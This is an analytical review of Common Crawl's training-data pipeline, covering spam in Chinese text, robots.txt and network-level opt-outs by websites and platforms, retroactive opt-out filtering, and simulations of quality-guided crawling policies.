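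Zhang and colleagues found 106,671 polluted tokens across the 11 corpora, 96% of which each occurred in only one corpus. Adult and gambling phrases also changed quickly from year to year. A fixed list of spam phrases would therefore not solve the problem.

It is less clear why the archive's pollution more than doubled between February 2025, when it was 38.0%, and February 2026. Spam may have spread on the Chinese web, or CCBot may have run into a large cluster of spam sites, as it did in 2017. The audit used one snapshot per year, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The high figure is consistent with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding of relatively little adult content in the archive as a whole, because Chinese makes up only a twentieth of it.

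### Where Chinese text is lost

Chinese accounts for 5.19% of the archive's text records and 3.6% of CulturaX's tokens (227 billion of 6.3 trillion). Filtering thus appears to reduce the Chinese share by roughly 31% from its level in the archive.

Spam removal alone could explain a drop of this size. If filters removed a third of the Chinese text as spam and nothing from other languages, the Chinese share would fall from 5.2% to about 3.5%. Filters actually remove text from every language, so this example shows only that the share could fall this much without the loss of useful Chinese pages.

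The crawler's effect on the Chinese share depends on how much of the web is Chinese. OBDILCI estimates 19.0% for the whole web, and relative to that figure the crawl reduces the Chinese share by 73%. On a logarithmic scale, where successive reductions add up, the crawl accounts for about 78% of the total decline and filtering for 22%. But on OBDILCI's list of popular sites, only 2.8% of pages are in Chinese. Relative to those sites, the crawl nearly doubles the Chinese share, and filtering reverses part of that increase.

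The estimate for filtering has weaknesses too, because it compares records with tokens and because the snapshots behind CulturaX are older than some of those that Zhang and colleagues examined. Chinese also makes up about 5% of the archive's text measured in bytes, so the unit probably matters less than the difference in dates.

The language filters of English-only corpora such as C4 and FineWeb remove nearly all the Chinese text that CCBot fetches, so fetching more of it would make no difference to these corpora.

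## Who blocks the crawler, from surveys of robots.txt files

Filters discard pages that CCBot has already fetched, but website owners can also keep it from fetching their pages, usually with a robots.txt file. These files are public, so researchers can count the sites that block each crawler.

### How a robots.txt rule works

The rule that keeps CCBot away from a whole site has two lines. `User-agent: CCBot` names the crawler, and `Disallow: /` bars it from every path that begins with a slash, which is every path on the site, while `Disallow: /archive/` would bar it only from that directory. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler that has no rules of its own. Common Crawl's own robots.txt, for example, lets all crawlers fetch everything on its site except search queries.

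CCBot follows these rules in practice. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites that barred AI crawlers, one by using an asterisk to cover all crawlers and the other by naming them, and logged visits for six months from September 2024. CCBot obeyed the files. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read robots.txt but fetched pages anyway. Site owners who still see CCBot in their logs after blocking it may be seeing another crawler that uses its name. Common Crawl warns of this on its *CCBot* page and lists the real crawler's network addresses there.

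Robots.txt rules apply to crawlers by name, so a site that blocks only GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, stays open to CCBot. OpenAI or anyone else can get the site's pages from Common Crawl. This gap is common on ordinary websites. Lawenda found that among sites in five countries that opt out by naming AI crawlers, the share that also blocks CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

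Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and the researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. Such agreements can give one company text that open corpora lack.

A robots.txt rule also has no effect on pages that CCBot fetched before reading the rule. Common Crawl rechecks robots.txt files periodically, but earlier snapshots and the corpora made from them keep their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 URLs from popular domains in each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred CCBot from those pages by August 2025. Corpus builders can still use the old text but get no newer pages from these sites, so this part of the corpus gradually goes out of date.

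Common Crawl has saved the robots.txt files from each crawl since 2016, as a user pointed out in the mailing-list thread *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025). Researchers can therefore often tell roughly when a site began to block CCBot.

### The first large audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the first large audit of the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It covers the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, about 3,950 distinct domains in total, and a random sample of 10,000 from the 10.1 million domains that occur in all three. It uses the Wayback Machine to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

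In the survey, a token counted as restricted if its domain fully barred the crawlers of at least one organisation on a list that included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. For the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, depending on the corpus. The steep rise began just after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023.

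These figures measure opposition to AI crawlers in general, so they overstate what Common Crawl lost. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. At least 12.6% of the tokens came from sites that blocked OpenAI but allowed CCBot. The three corpora lost nothing, because their builders had used snapshots from 2023 or earlier.

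The audit may also have missed some blocks. Liu and colleagues estimate that the program Longpre and colleagues wrote to read robots.txt files made errors in about 10% of cases, often by overlooking rules that bar crawlers. Longpre and colleagues have since corrected the program.

Terms of service restricted much more text than robots.txt did. Between 45 and 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or use for AI, though the estimates are imprecise, especially for RefinedWeb (52.8% ± 30.3 percentage points). Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers do not follow such terms, so the terms may matter in court but do little to keep pages out of the archive.

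Lawenda also looked for opt-outs in terms of service and found them on at most 0.092% of reachable sites in any of the five countries. This is compatible with the result from Longpre and colleagues, because they weighted sites by how much text they had and included general bans on crawling, while Lawenda counted each site once and looked only for clauses on AI training or text and data mining.

### Popular sites and ordinary sites

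The share of sites that block AI crawlers depends heavily on which sites a survey includes, as the table shows.

| Survey | Date | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Top 2,000 domains by tokens in three corpora | Bars at least one listed organisation | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random sample of domains in all three corpora | Bars at least one listed organisation | 3.4% |
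| Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | 2,551 sites that stayed in the top 5,000 for two years | Bars at least one AI crawler by name | 12–14% |
| Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | 37,904 other sites that stayed in the top 100,000 | Bars at least one AI crawler by name | 8–10% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited sites | Bars CCBot | 9.5% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any opt-out from AI training outside terms of service | 0.70–3.82% |

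Even within a single survey, popular sites are more likely to block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites bar GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 10.6% of the top million. Blocking also varies by subject, with more than 14% of news and entertainment sites barring GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

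Popular sites also tend to attract links, and Common Crawl sets higher page limits for well-linked sites. The percentage of sites that block CCBot therefore probably understates the percentage of pages that the blocks keep it from fetching.

Surveys also differ in how they treat rules that apply to all crawlers. Liu and colleagues exclude sites that use an asterisk to bar every crawler, because such a rule shows no particular objection to AI, although it also bars CCBot. When Lawenda included these sites, the range across the five countries rose from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%.

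Liu and colleagues found that restrictions among the most popular sites leveled off and then fell slightly by late 2024. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their explicit rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI. These sites may still block CCBot, because robots.txt can set separate rules for each crawler.

### News outlets and partisan sites

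News sites added restrictions faster than most other sites. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains were restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared blocking with the reliability ratings that the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check gave 3,668 outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Of the politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

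GPTBot doesn't supply Common Crawl, so those percentages are only indirect evidence about open corpora. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, give separate figures for CCBot. They used the Internet Archive to trace the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites that barred CCBot rose from 4.79% in September 2023 to 32.79% four months later and 48.31% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 0.97% to 3.14%.

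Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers. The study's findings agree closely with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, but both studies rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any errors in those ratings affect both.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone doesn't explain why reputable publishers block more than misinformation sites do, although reputable publishers' larger size and technical staff might contribute. Of 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites, 10 had no rule that fully barred an AI crawler. Some misinformation sites may even want AI companies to use their text. Liu and colleagues found popular right-wing misinformation sites among those that explicitly invite GPTBot.

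But misinformation sites may be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. Under the name anthropic-ai, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. They did not run this test under CCBot's name, so it is unclear how many of these sites would have refused Common Crawl.

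Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for effects in FineWeb. Between its first release of 2020 text and a 2025 release, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking could account for a fall of this size. If the share of such outlets that bar CCBot rose from about 5% to 48%, as among the reputable sites above, and the blocking outlets were of average size, 0.46% would fall to about

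$$0.46\%\times\frac{1-0.48}{1-0.05}\approx0.25\%$$

The close match may be a coincidence. The two studies used different lists of outlets, large publishers may block the crawler more often than small ones, and changes in the crawl could also have reduced the share. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim causation.

Longpre and colleagues estimate that news sites and periodicals supply 11.5% of the tokens in C4 and 22.9% in Dolma, so highly rated outlets evidently account for only a small part of the news text in these corpora.

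Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured partisanship by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared a site's links on Twitter. About 7% of sites shared mostly by one side bar GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of the others. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, the two groups of sites barred CCBot at similar rates, 3.0% and 2.6%. The difference therefore seems to have arisen with the spread of AI crawlers.

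The evidence that this changed FineWeb is weaker, because the paper gives conflicting figures. In its results section, the share of tokens from strongly partisan sites rises from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of 12%. Its discussion section reports increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right between the periods before and after 2023. The different periods may explain part of the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures. The 27.7% is probably a share of text from sites with a political score, since strongly partisan sites seem unlikely to supply more than a quarter of all FineWeb text.

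The educational quality of FineWeb's text did not fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 text samples from each FineWeb release with the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. But the classifier favors school-level teaching material, so its scores would hardly change if good journalism were lost.

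### Rules that platforms set

Online shop platforms, hosting companies and other providers write robots.txt files for thousands of sites at once, so a file may not reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda tried to identify who wrote each opt-out by comparing the files with providers' templates and with one another.

About 1.3% of the sites that responded opted out (45,837 of 3,445,751). The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, 71% of Slovak ones and 15 to 20% of opt-outs in the other three countries.

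A single shop platform, Shoptet, explains most of the Czech and Slovak figures. Its template adds this line to a shop's robots.txt:

`Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`

Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that the line had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. When Lawenda opened a trial shop that November, Shoptet had preselected the setting. Excluding the shops that use this template's opt-out would lower the Czech rate from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

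The line opts the shop's text out of AI training but doesn't bar CCBot from fetching the pages, so Shoptet's shops still appear in snapshots. Of the Czech sites that Common Crawl recorded in all three crawls from July to September 2026, 4.95% opted out, compared with 1.04% of those it recorded only once. Lawenda attributes the difference mainly to platform shops. To respect these opt-outs, a corpus builder would have to check the robots.txt files separately, because these pages remain in the snapshots even though CCBot follows crawling rules.

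Other platforms do block crawlers by default. Of 2,558 Polish shops on the platform IdoSell, 95.2% carry its block on AI crawlers. Across the platforms in Lawenda's study, default settings were active on 60 to 95% of sites, while settings that owners must switch on were active on at most 2.1%. The website builder Squarespace has an opt-in setting, which only 0.19% of its live sites in the five countries had used.

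Site owners may object to AI training even when few of them use an option to block crawlers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that over 97% wanted a way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They recruited participants through artists' professional networks and social circles, so the survey may overrepresent people who follow the issue.

In a separate sample of artists' websites, 49 of the 293 on Squarespace (17%) had switched on its AI opt-out. None of the sites on the paid version of the website builder Wix had edited robots.txt, although Wix allowed it. Carbonmade, an online portfolio service, blocked GPTBot and CCBot on every site by default.

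### The opt-outs that Common Crawl's domain lists miss

Lawenda took the domains for the five-country survey from Common Crawl's records. Sites that have long blocked CCBot rarely appear in those records, so the survey misses many of the sites it was meant to count.

In the random sample from Slovakia's registry, 2.94% of reachable sites on the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The rate for the whole sample was 4.30%, so the list understates the Slovak rate by about a third.

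Sites that block CCBot by name account for the difference. They make up 2.75% of the reachable sites off the list and 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that don't name CCBot are about equally common in both groups, at 2.03% and 2.59%. Across both groups, about 2.1% of reachable Slovak domains block CCBot by name, compared with the 9.5% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found among the million most visited sites worldwide.

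The missing sites also skew estimates of who sets the robots.txt rules. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, offers its customers a ready-made robots.txt that bars CCBot. The Slovak sample contained 47 sites with this file, and 46 were missing from the Common Crawl list. Lawenda's upper figure of 2.1% for optional settings comes from the lists, so it probably understates how many Cloudflare customers have switched on the ready-made file.

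Platform defaults made up 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample. Shops with Shoptet's opt-out stay on the list, while many sites that block CCBot drop off it. The other four registries don't publish their domains, so nobody can apply the same correction to those countries.

*Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, gives a rough idea of how many sites block CCBot worldwide. It cites data from HTTP Archive, which regularly tests large numbers of websites, showing that about 492,000 sites name CCBot in robots.txt and about 95% of those block it. The article also reports that Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt file has reached 3.8 million domains. If every copy blocks CCBot, the HTTP Archive count must leave out most of them.

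### Blocks that robots.txt does not show

A server can also block a crawler that robots.txt doesn't disallow. Many websites use a content delivery network, a company's system of servers that passes pages on to visitors and can block some of them. Cloudflare runs one of the largest. Firewalls and hosting companies can also block crawlers.

In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched Common Crawl's late-2023 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2023-50, for sites that refused CCBot even though their robots.txt allowed it. They used 147 text patterns to separate deliberate refusals from ordinary error pages. About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of all sites in the snapshot, explicitly refused CCBot. Around 80% of these sites refused every request, so retrying later would seldom have helped.

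Most of these refusals came from one company, the hosting group Newfold Digital. The firewall program ModSecurity blocked the crawler at 70% of the refusing domains, and 92% of those belonged to Newfold, which had a rule blocking CCBot by name. That one rule kept Common Crawl out of more than half a million sites. Ansar and colleagues counted only refusals with a recognisable message, so the true number was probably higher.

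Among popular sites, network blocking may be as common as blocking through robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% blocked both crawlers, and only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Surveys of robots.txt files would have missed nearly all of these blocks. The test didn't include CCBot, which sites can treat differently from Anthropic's crawlers.

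At that time, few sites used Cloudflare's switch for blocking AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues could determine the setting for 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare's network, and 107 of them (5.7%) had turned blocking on. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it was changing the default to block AI crawlers. Search Engine Journal says that Cloudflare now blocks these crawlers on every new domain unless someone turns the setting off, but Lawenda writes that the company asks the owners of new domains whether to block them.

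Ansar and colleagues note that Cloudflare classes CCBot as an AI bot. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, a Common Crawl post for website marketers, Burns (2026) says that network and firewall defaults now silently block crawlers that collect training data, but gives no numbers.

Network blocking may have contributed to the fall in registered domains in Common Crawl's snapshots since July 2025, but domain counts cannot distinguish it from other causes. Repeating the study by Ansar and colleagues on a recent snapshot would give better evidence, because Common Crawl also archives responses to failed requests.

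### Applying current rules to old snapshots

Developers can choose to respect opt-outs made after a page was crawled. The team behind Apertus, a pair of open Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, did this for its training data, which included FineWeb-Edu and the multilingual FineWeb2.

The team ranked domains by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2 and selected the top million English and the top million non-English domains. It downloaded the robots.txt files that were still available in January 2025 and checked them for rules against a list of AI crawlers. If a rule covered a page in January 2025, the team removed that page from all its data from 2013 to 2024. It estimated that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

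The English figure fits an earlier forecast by Longpre and colleagues, who expected the restricted share of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma to rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025, to between 7 and 11%. The comparison is rough because the corpora and the lists of crawlers differ.

The filter removes an average of 8%, but the share can vary by type of text. At the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found, it would remove more than half of the reputable news sites and less than a tenth of the misinformation sites. Applying current rules to old snapshots therefore extends the present imbalance to years when most reputable outlets still admitted crawlers. The loss may matter little for benchmark scores, since *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant gap from respecting opt-outs in its experiments.

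The filter also missed some objections. The Apertus team kept a site's text if its robots.txt was unavailable, for example because the site had gone offline, and did not check domains outside the top million in each group. Checking robots.txt doesn't reveal whether a server or content delivery network blocks the crawler, or remove copies of an article from other sites that allow crawling.

Platform defaults could make this kind of filtering remove far more pages. If a developer repeated the exercise today and treated Shoptet's robots.txt line as an opt-out, the filter would remove the platform's Czech and Slovak shops' pages from every earlier year as well, even though Shoptet introduced the setting in 2026. The pages would remain in Common Crawl's archive, because the developer would be filtering only its own copy. Owners who want them deleted from the archive have to ask Common Crawl.

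## Whether the crawler fetches what filters keep, from simulations

Robots.txt files and firewalls limit which pages CCBot can fetch. Common Crawl's ranking and page budgets narrow the choice further, and corpus builders discard most of what it fetches. Researchers have used simulations to test whether a crawler that chose pages differently would fetch more of the text that builders keep.

A simulation replays a crawl over previously collected pages. The researcher changes the order in which the simulated crawler fetches pages, or the number it fetches from each host, and stops it after a fixed number of fetches. A quality classifier then scores the pages. Because the whole collection is available, the researcher can also calculate the result for an oracle, an imaginary crawler that knows in advance where the high-scoring pages are.

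The simulations run every crawling policy on the same pages, so the comparison between policies is fair. But a simulated crawler can't find pages missing from the collection, and the simulations leave out slow servers and dead links.

### Ordering pages by links or by classifier score

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, simulated crawls across 900 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a research collection taken from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and followed links. One always chose the known page with the most incoming links, another chose at random, and a third chose the page the DCLM classifier scored highest.

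Yu and colleagues then trained a model with 411 million parameters on 20 million pages from each crawl. In some runs the crawler collected 40 million pages and the classifier selected the best half. The oracle model trained on pages from the top-scoring 10% of the entire collection. The table gives each model's average score on 23 tasks as a share of the oracle model's.

| Crawling order | Pages collected | Share of oracle score |
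|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Random | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Classifier score | 20 million | 95.3% |

Choosing the most-linked pages was worse than choosing pages at random. Each model was trained only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance, but choosing by links also came last when the crawlers collected twice as many pages. The result applies only loosely to Common Crawl, which ranks whole sites by harmonic centrality instead of counting the links to single pages.

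The oracle uses the same classifier as the winning crawler, so 95.3% means that the crawler came close to the best selection this classifier can make. Other selections did better on some tasks. In reading comprehension, the model trained on the classifier-guided crawl scored below the models trained on the better half of 40 million pages.

Yu and colleagues estimate that a link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match the classifier-guided one, which collected 20 million, or 21% as many. The 21% figure overstates the saving, because a crawler has to download a page before the classifier can score it. Including every page that the classifier-guided crawler would have to download raises the figure to 48%.

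In *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling*, Pezzuti, MacAvaney and Tonellotto (2025) avoid these extra downloads by giving an unseen page the score of a page that links to it. The method relies on good pages tending to link to other good pages, a pattern that Yu and colleagues also found. In a replay over 29 million ClueWeb22 pages, the method found up to 149% more pages relevant to natural-language questions than a crawler that followed links in the order it found them. For keyword searches, the gain was at most 20%. The researchers judged the crawls by search results, so their experiment supports this way of scoring pages but doesn't show that it would help a language model.

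### Quality differences between hosts

Ostendorff asked how a crawler should divide its fetches among hosts, using pages from Common Crawl. He extracted the text from 224 randomly chosen WARC files, about 0.25% of the snapshot CC-MAIN-2024-10, and kept hosts with at least three documents. This left 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts.

He scored the documents with ten fastText classifiers: one from DCLM, one that is a fast imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, three from NVIDIA's Nemotron project, and five from GneissWeb, a corpus IBM made by filtering FineWeb. Six predict how useful a document is for pretraining, and four detect topics such as medicine.

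If a host's pages all had similar scores, a crawler could judge the host from a few of them. Ostendorff measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in page scores that lies between hosts:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share of variance in scores that lies between hosts would be 1 if all pages on a host scored the same, and 0 if knowing the host did not help predict a page's score. For DCLM's classifier, in a smaller sample, the variance was 0.0596 between hosts and 0.0461 within them, a share of 0.56. In the main sample, the shares for the ten classifiers ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. Because only about half the variation lies between hosts, a small sample of a host's pages is informative but not reliable.

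### Which hosts to crawl, and how deeply

Ostendorff first simulated crawlers that fetched whole hosts in different orders until they had 10% of the documents. Ordering hosts by harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order, depending on the classifier. An oracle ordering, based on each host's actual share of high-quality pages, collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as random order.

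A random tenth of the documents contains about a tenth of the high-quality pages. By comparison, centrality found roughly 7 to 18% of them and the oracle 40 to 80%. The oracle's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Many hosts have only a few documents in the sample, so knowing a host's share of high-quality pages comes close to knowing which pages are high-quality.

Low rank was not a good sign of junk in these simulations, since centrality order beat random order by only a factor of 1.8. This is weak evidence against the Common Crawl director's belief that a larger crawl would bring in more junk from lower-ranked pages, because all the simulated hosts were already in a snapshot, and a crawl ten times as large would reach hosts ranked still lower.

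In a second simulation, Ostendorff varied how many pages the crawler fetched from each host. One policy fetched the same small number from every host. Another fully crawled the most central hosts until the budget ran out. His proposed policy, sample-then-deepen, fetched three pages per host, scored them, then fully crawled the hosts whose samples scored best.

Suppose 100 hosts have 100 pages each. Half the pages are good on 10 of the hosts, and 2% are good on the other 90. With a budget of 1,000 fetches, uniform depth takes ten pages from each host and collects about 68 good ones. Sampling three pages per host uses 300 fetches and finds about 20 good ones. If the samples correctly identify the good hosts, the remaining 700 fetches bring in about 350 more. The samples will sometimes miss a good host, since a host with 50% good pages has a one-in-eight chance of yielding none in three fetches.

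On the real data, sample-then-deepen collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as uniform depth and came close to the oracle. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because any policy that fetches nearly every page finds nearly all the high-quality ones. Going deeper into central hosts barely improved on uniform depth.

A three-page sample predicted the quality of a host's remaining pages only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect prediction). Five pages raised it to 0.57. This accuracy was enough because the policy only has to find hosts that are much better than average.

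Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, did not test the policy in a live crawl or train a model on the pages it selects. The three pages also came from a set CCBot had already chosen, but on an unfamiliar site, the first three pages might be a home page, a contact form and a privacy notice.

### High-quality pages that the real crawl left out

Common Crawl publishes a host index that can be used to check its actual crawl. The index has a row for every known host in each crawl (*Introducing the Host Index*, 2025). Ostendorff used it to get each host's coverage, here the share of its known URLs that CCBot had fetched. He compared this with quality density, the share of a host's fetched pages that GneissWeb's filter keeps. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the filter keeps a page that passes its classifiers and at least one of two other checks, for readability and for an abnormal number of tokens.

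Across 5.65 million hosts in CC-MAIN-2024-10, the rank correlation between coverage and quality density was −0.08. In five other snapshots from 2021 to 2024, it ranged from −0.057 to −0.151. So CCBot does not fetch a larger share of a host's pages when the host has a higher density of high-quality text. But most of the hosts were almost fully crawled, so how CCBot divides its fetches among hosts matters mainly for the minority with many unfetched pages.

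To estimate what CCBot missed on those hosts, Ostendorff multiplied each host's unfetched URLs by its quality density and added up the results:

$$M=\sum_h (K_h-F_h)\,q_h$$

Here $K_h$ is the number of known URLs on host $h$, $F_h$ is the number fetched, and $q_h$ is the quality density. A host with 10,000 known URLs, 1,000 of them fetched, and a quality density of 30% adds 2,700 pages to the total. The total for the snapshot was 58 million high-quality pages.

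At an assumed 1,000 tokens per page, that is about 58 billion tokens. IBM says GneissWeb has more than 10 trillion tokens, an average of a little over 100 billion from each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots. The missing text would be more than half of what an average snapshot contributed.

The estimate assumes that unfetched pages are as good as the fetched pages on the same host. They may be worse, because Common Crawl sorts a host's URLs by score before cutting the list to fit the budget, so the pages it leaves out have weaker links or a history of failed or unchanged fetches. Unfetched URLs may also lead to duplicates or fail to load. In Nagel's figures for early 2023, about a quarter of the URLs on a fetch list failed. At that rate, the estimate of 58 million would fall to about 44 million.

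Pages that CCBot skipped that month because they were still fresh should not inflate the figure. Common Crawl says these pages keep the status "fetched" in CrawlDB, and the host index appears to take its counts from CrawlDB.

About 62% of the estimated missing pages are on 369,534 hosts that have below-median coverage and a quality density in the top tenth. Ostendorff calls these hosts hidden gems. Some may qualify by chance, because a host with only two fetched pages, both good, has a density of 100%. Host rankings change slowly, with rank correlations of at least 0.85 over periods of up to 15 months, so a host whose low rank limits its budget will probably stay limited for a long time.

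Among hosts whose type a simple keyword method could identify, news sites and scholarly repositories were the most common. Sites under .uk held 23% of the missing pages but made up 6.1% of hosts. Part of this shortfall may be a backlog, since the faulty exclusion list that kept CCBot away from co.uk addresses was corrected only four months before this snapshot.

Ostendorff also extrapolates to more than 100 snapshots and gets about 6 trillion tokens, a figure he calls illustrative. The true number of distinct tokens is probably much lower, because CCBot may miss the same pages month after month.

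### How language distorts the comparison

Several of the classifiers were trained on English text and give unreliable scores to other languages. DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Nemotron's quality classifier scored non-English hosts lower than English ones, at 0.37 compared with 0.49.

Centrality also varies with language, so mixing languages can hide or reverse the relation between centrality and quality. For DCLM's classifier, the correlation between harmonic centrality and score was −0.083 across all hosts, but +0.064 among English hosts and +0.017 among the others. For two multilingual classifiers, the correlations among non-English hosts were +0.137 and +0.186. Within a language, better-linked hosts tend to score slightly higher, but Ostendorff did not show that ranking hosts separately by language would collect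 more good pages.

DCLM's case is also somewhat artificial, because the DCLM-Baseline pipeline removed non-English pages before applying the classifier, so the classifier's high scores for those pages never affected the corpus. Centrality order did worse than random order in this case, which may be partly due to pages that the full set of filters would have removed anyway.

Ostendorff suggests that language may also help explain why Yu and colleagues found a negative relation between links and quality. Language is unlikely to explain their crawling results, though, because they simulated crawls only on English pages.

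The test of the real crawl is also biased toward English. According to Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026), the labels come from checking which pages in FineWeb are also in GneissWeb. FineWeb is an English corpus, so an excellent Polish article counts as a fetched page that failed the filter. The 58 million missing pages are therefore almost all English, and the estimate does not measure how much good text CCBot misses in other languages.

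### Central and peripheral hosts in training data

Centrality may still help choose among pages a crawler has already collected. Badoni, Chen and Wang tested this in *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) with a method called WebGraphMix. They scored 13.9 million hosts in Common Crawl's web graph by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Facebook, Google and YouTube scored high, and small sites such as a personal writing blog scored low.

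They then selected documents from part of the DCLM pool, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, and tested them on 23 tasks.

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Highest scores on a measure close to PageRank | 39.6% |
| Half from central hosts, half from peripheral hosts | 41.4% |
| Highest classifier scores | 42.3% |
| Central and peripheral halves, combined with classifier scores | 43.8% |

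Selecting an equal mix of central and peripheral hosts beat random selection, but selecting only the central, best-linked hosts did not. Selecting only peripheral hosts helped most with factual knowledge, raising accuracy by 1.1 to 1.2 points. Badoni and colleagues suggest that central hosts contribute widely reusable patterns and peripheral hosts contribute specialised knowledge, but the evidence is mixed because both kinds of host improved reasoning by similar amounts.

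The 41.4% comes from the best of several mixtures, chosen using the same tasks that produced the score, so it probably overstates the gain a little. The benefit of combining centrality with classifier scores seems more reliable, because all 18 combinations tested at this size beat the classifier alone. With a 412-million-parameter model, the mixture without classifier scores gained only 0.1 points.

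The experiment supports crawling broadly, since a crawl confined to well-linked hosts would miss the peripheral half of the best mixture. It doesn't show how far out a crawler should go, because the pool included only hosts that CCBot had already reached.

### Whether Common Crawl should crawl for model training

Ostendorff considers the mismatch between coverage and quality expected, not a defect, because Common Crawl built its archive as a general sample of the web. Moving a fetch to a high-scoring news archive leaves one fewer for researchers who need other kinds of pages.

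Common Crawl's present policy already favors some parts of the web. In Ostendorff's simulation with a 10% budget, crawling in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains, while crawling in random order reached 422. The dispute is over whether classifier scores would be a better basis than links for deciding which parts to favor.

One objection is that the scores define quality poorly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) points out that classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's rest on the assumption that educational text makes better language models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filtering improves benchmark results largely by removing bad text, not because the remaining text closely resembles the good examples. It concludes that classifier filtering should be seen only as a way to match the data to the evaluations.

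DCLM's classifier and Nemotron's quality classifier also rank documents differently, with a rank correlation of −0.459 across 462,494 documents in several languages. A crawl guided by one would therefore often skip pages the other scores highly. Much of the difference may arise because they score non-English text in opposite ways. Choosing the wrong classifier would also be harder to correct in a crawler than in a filter.

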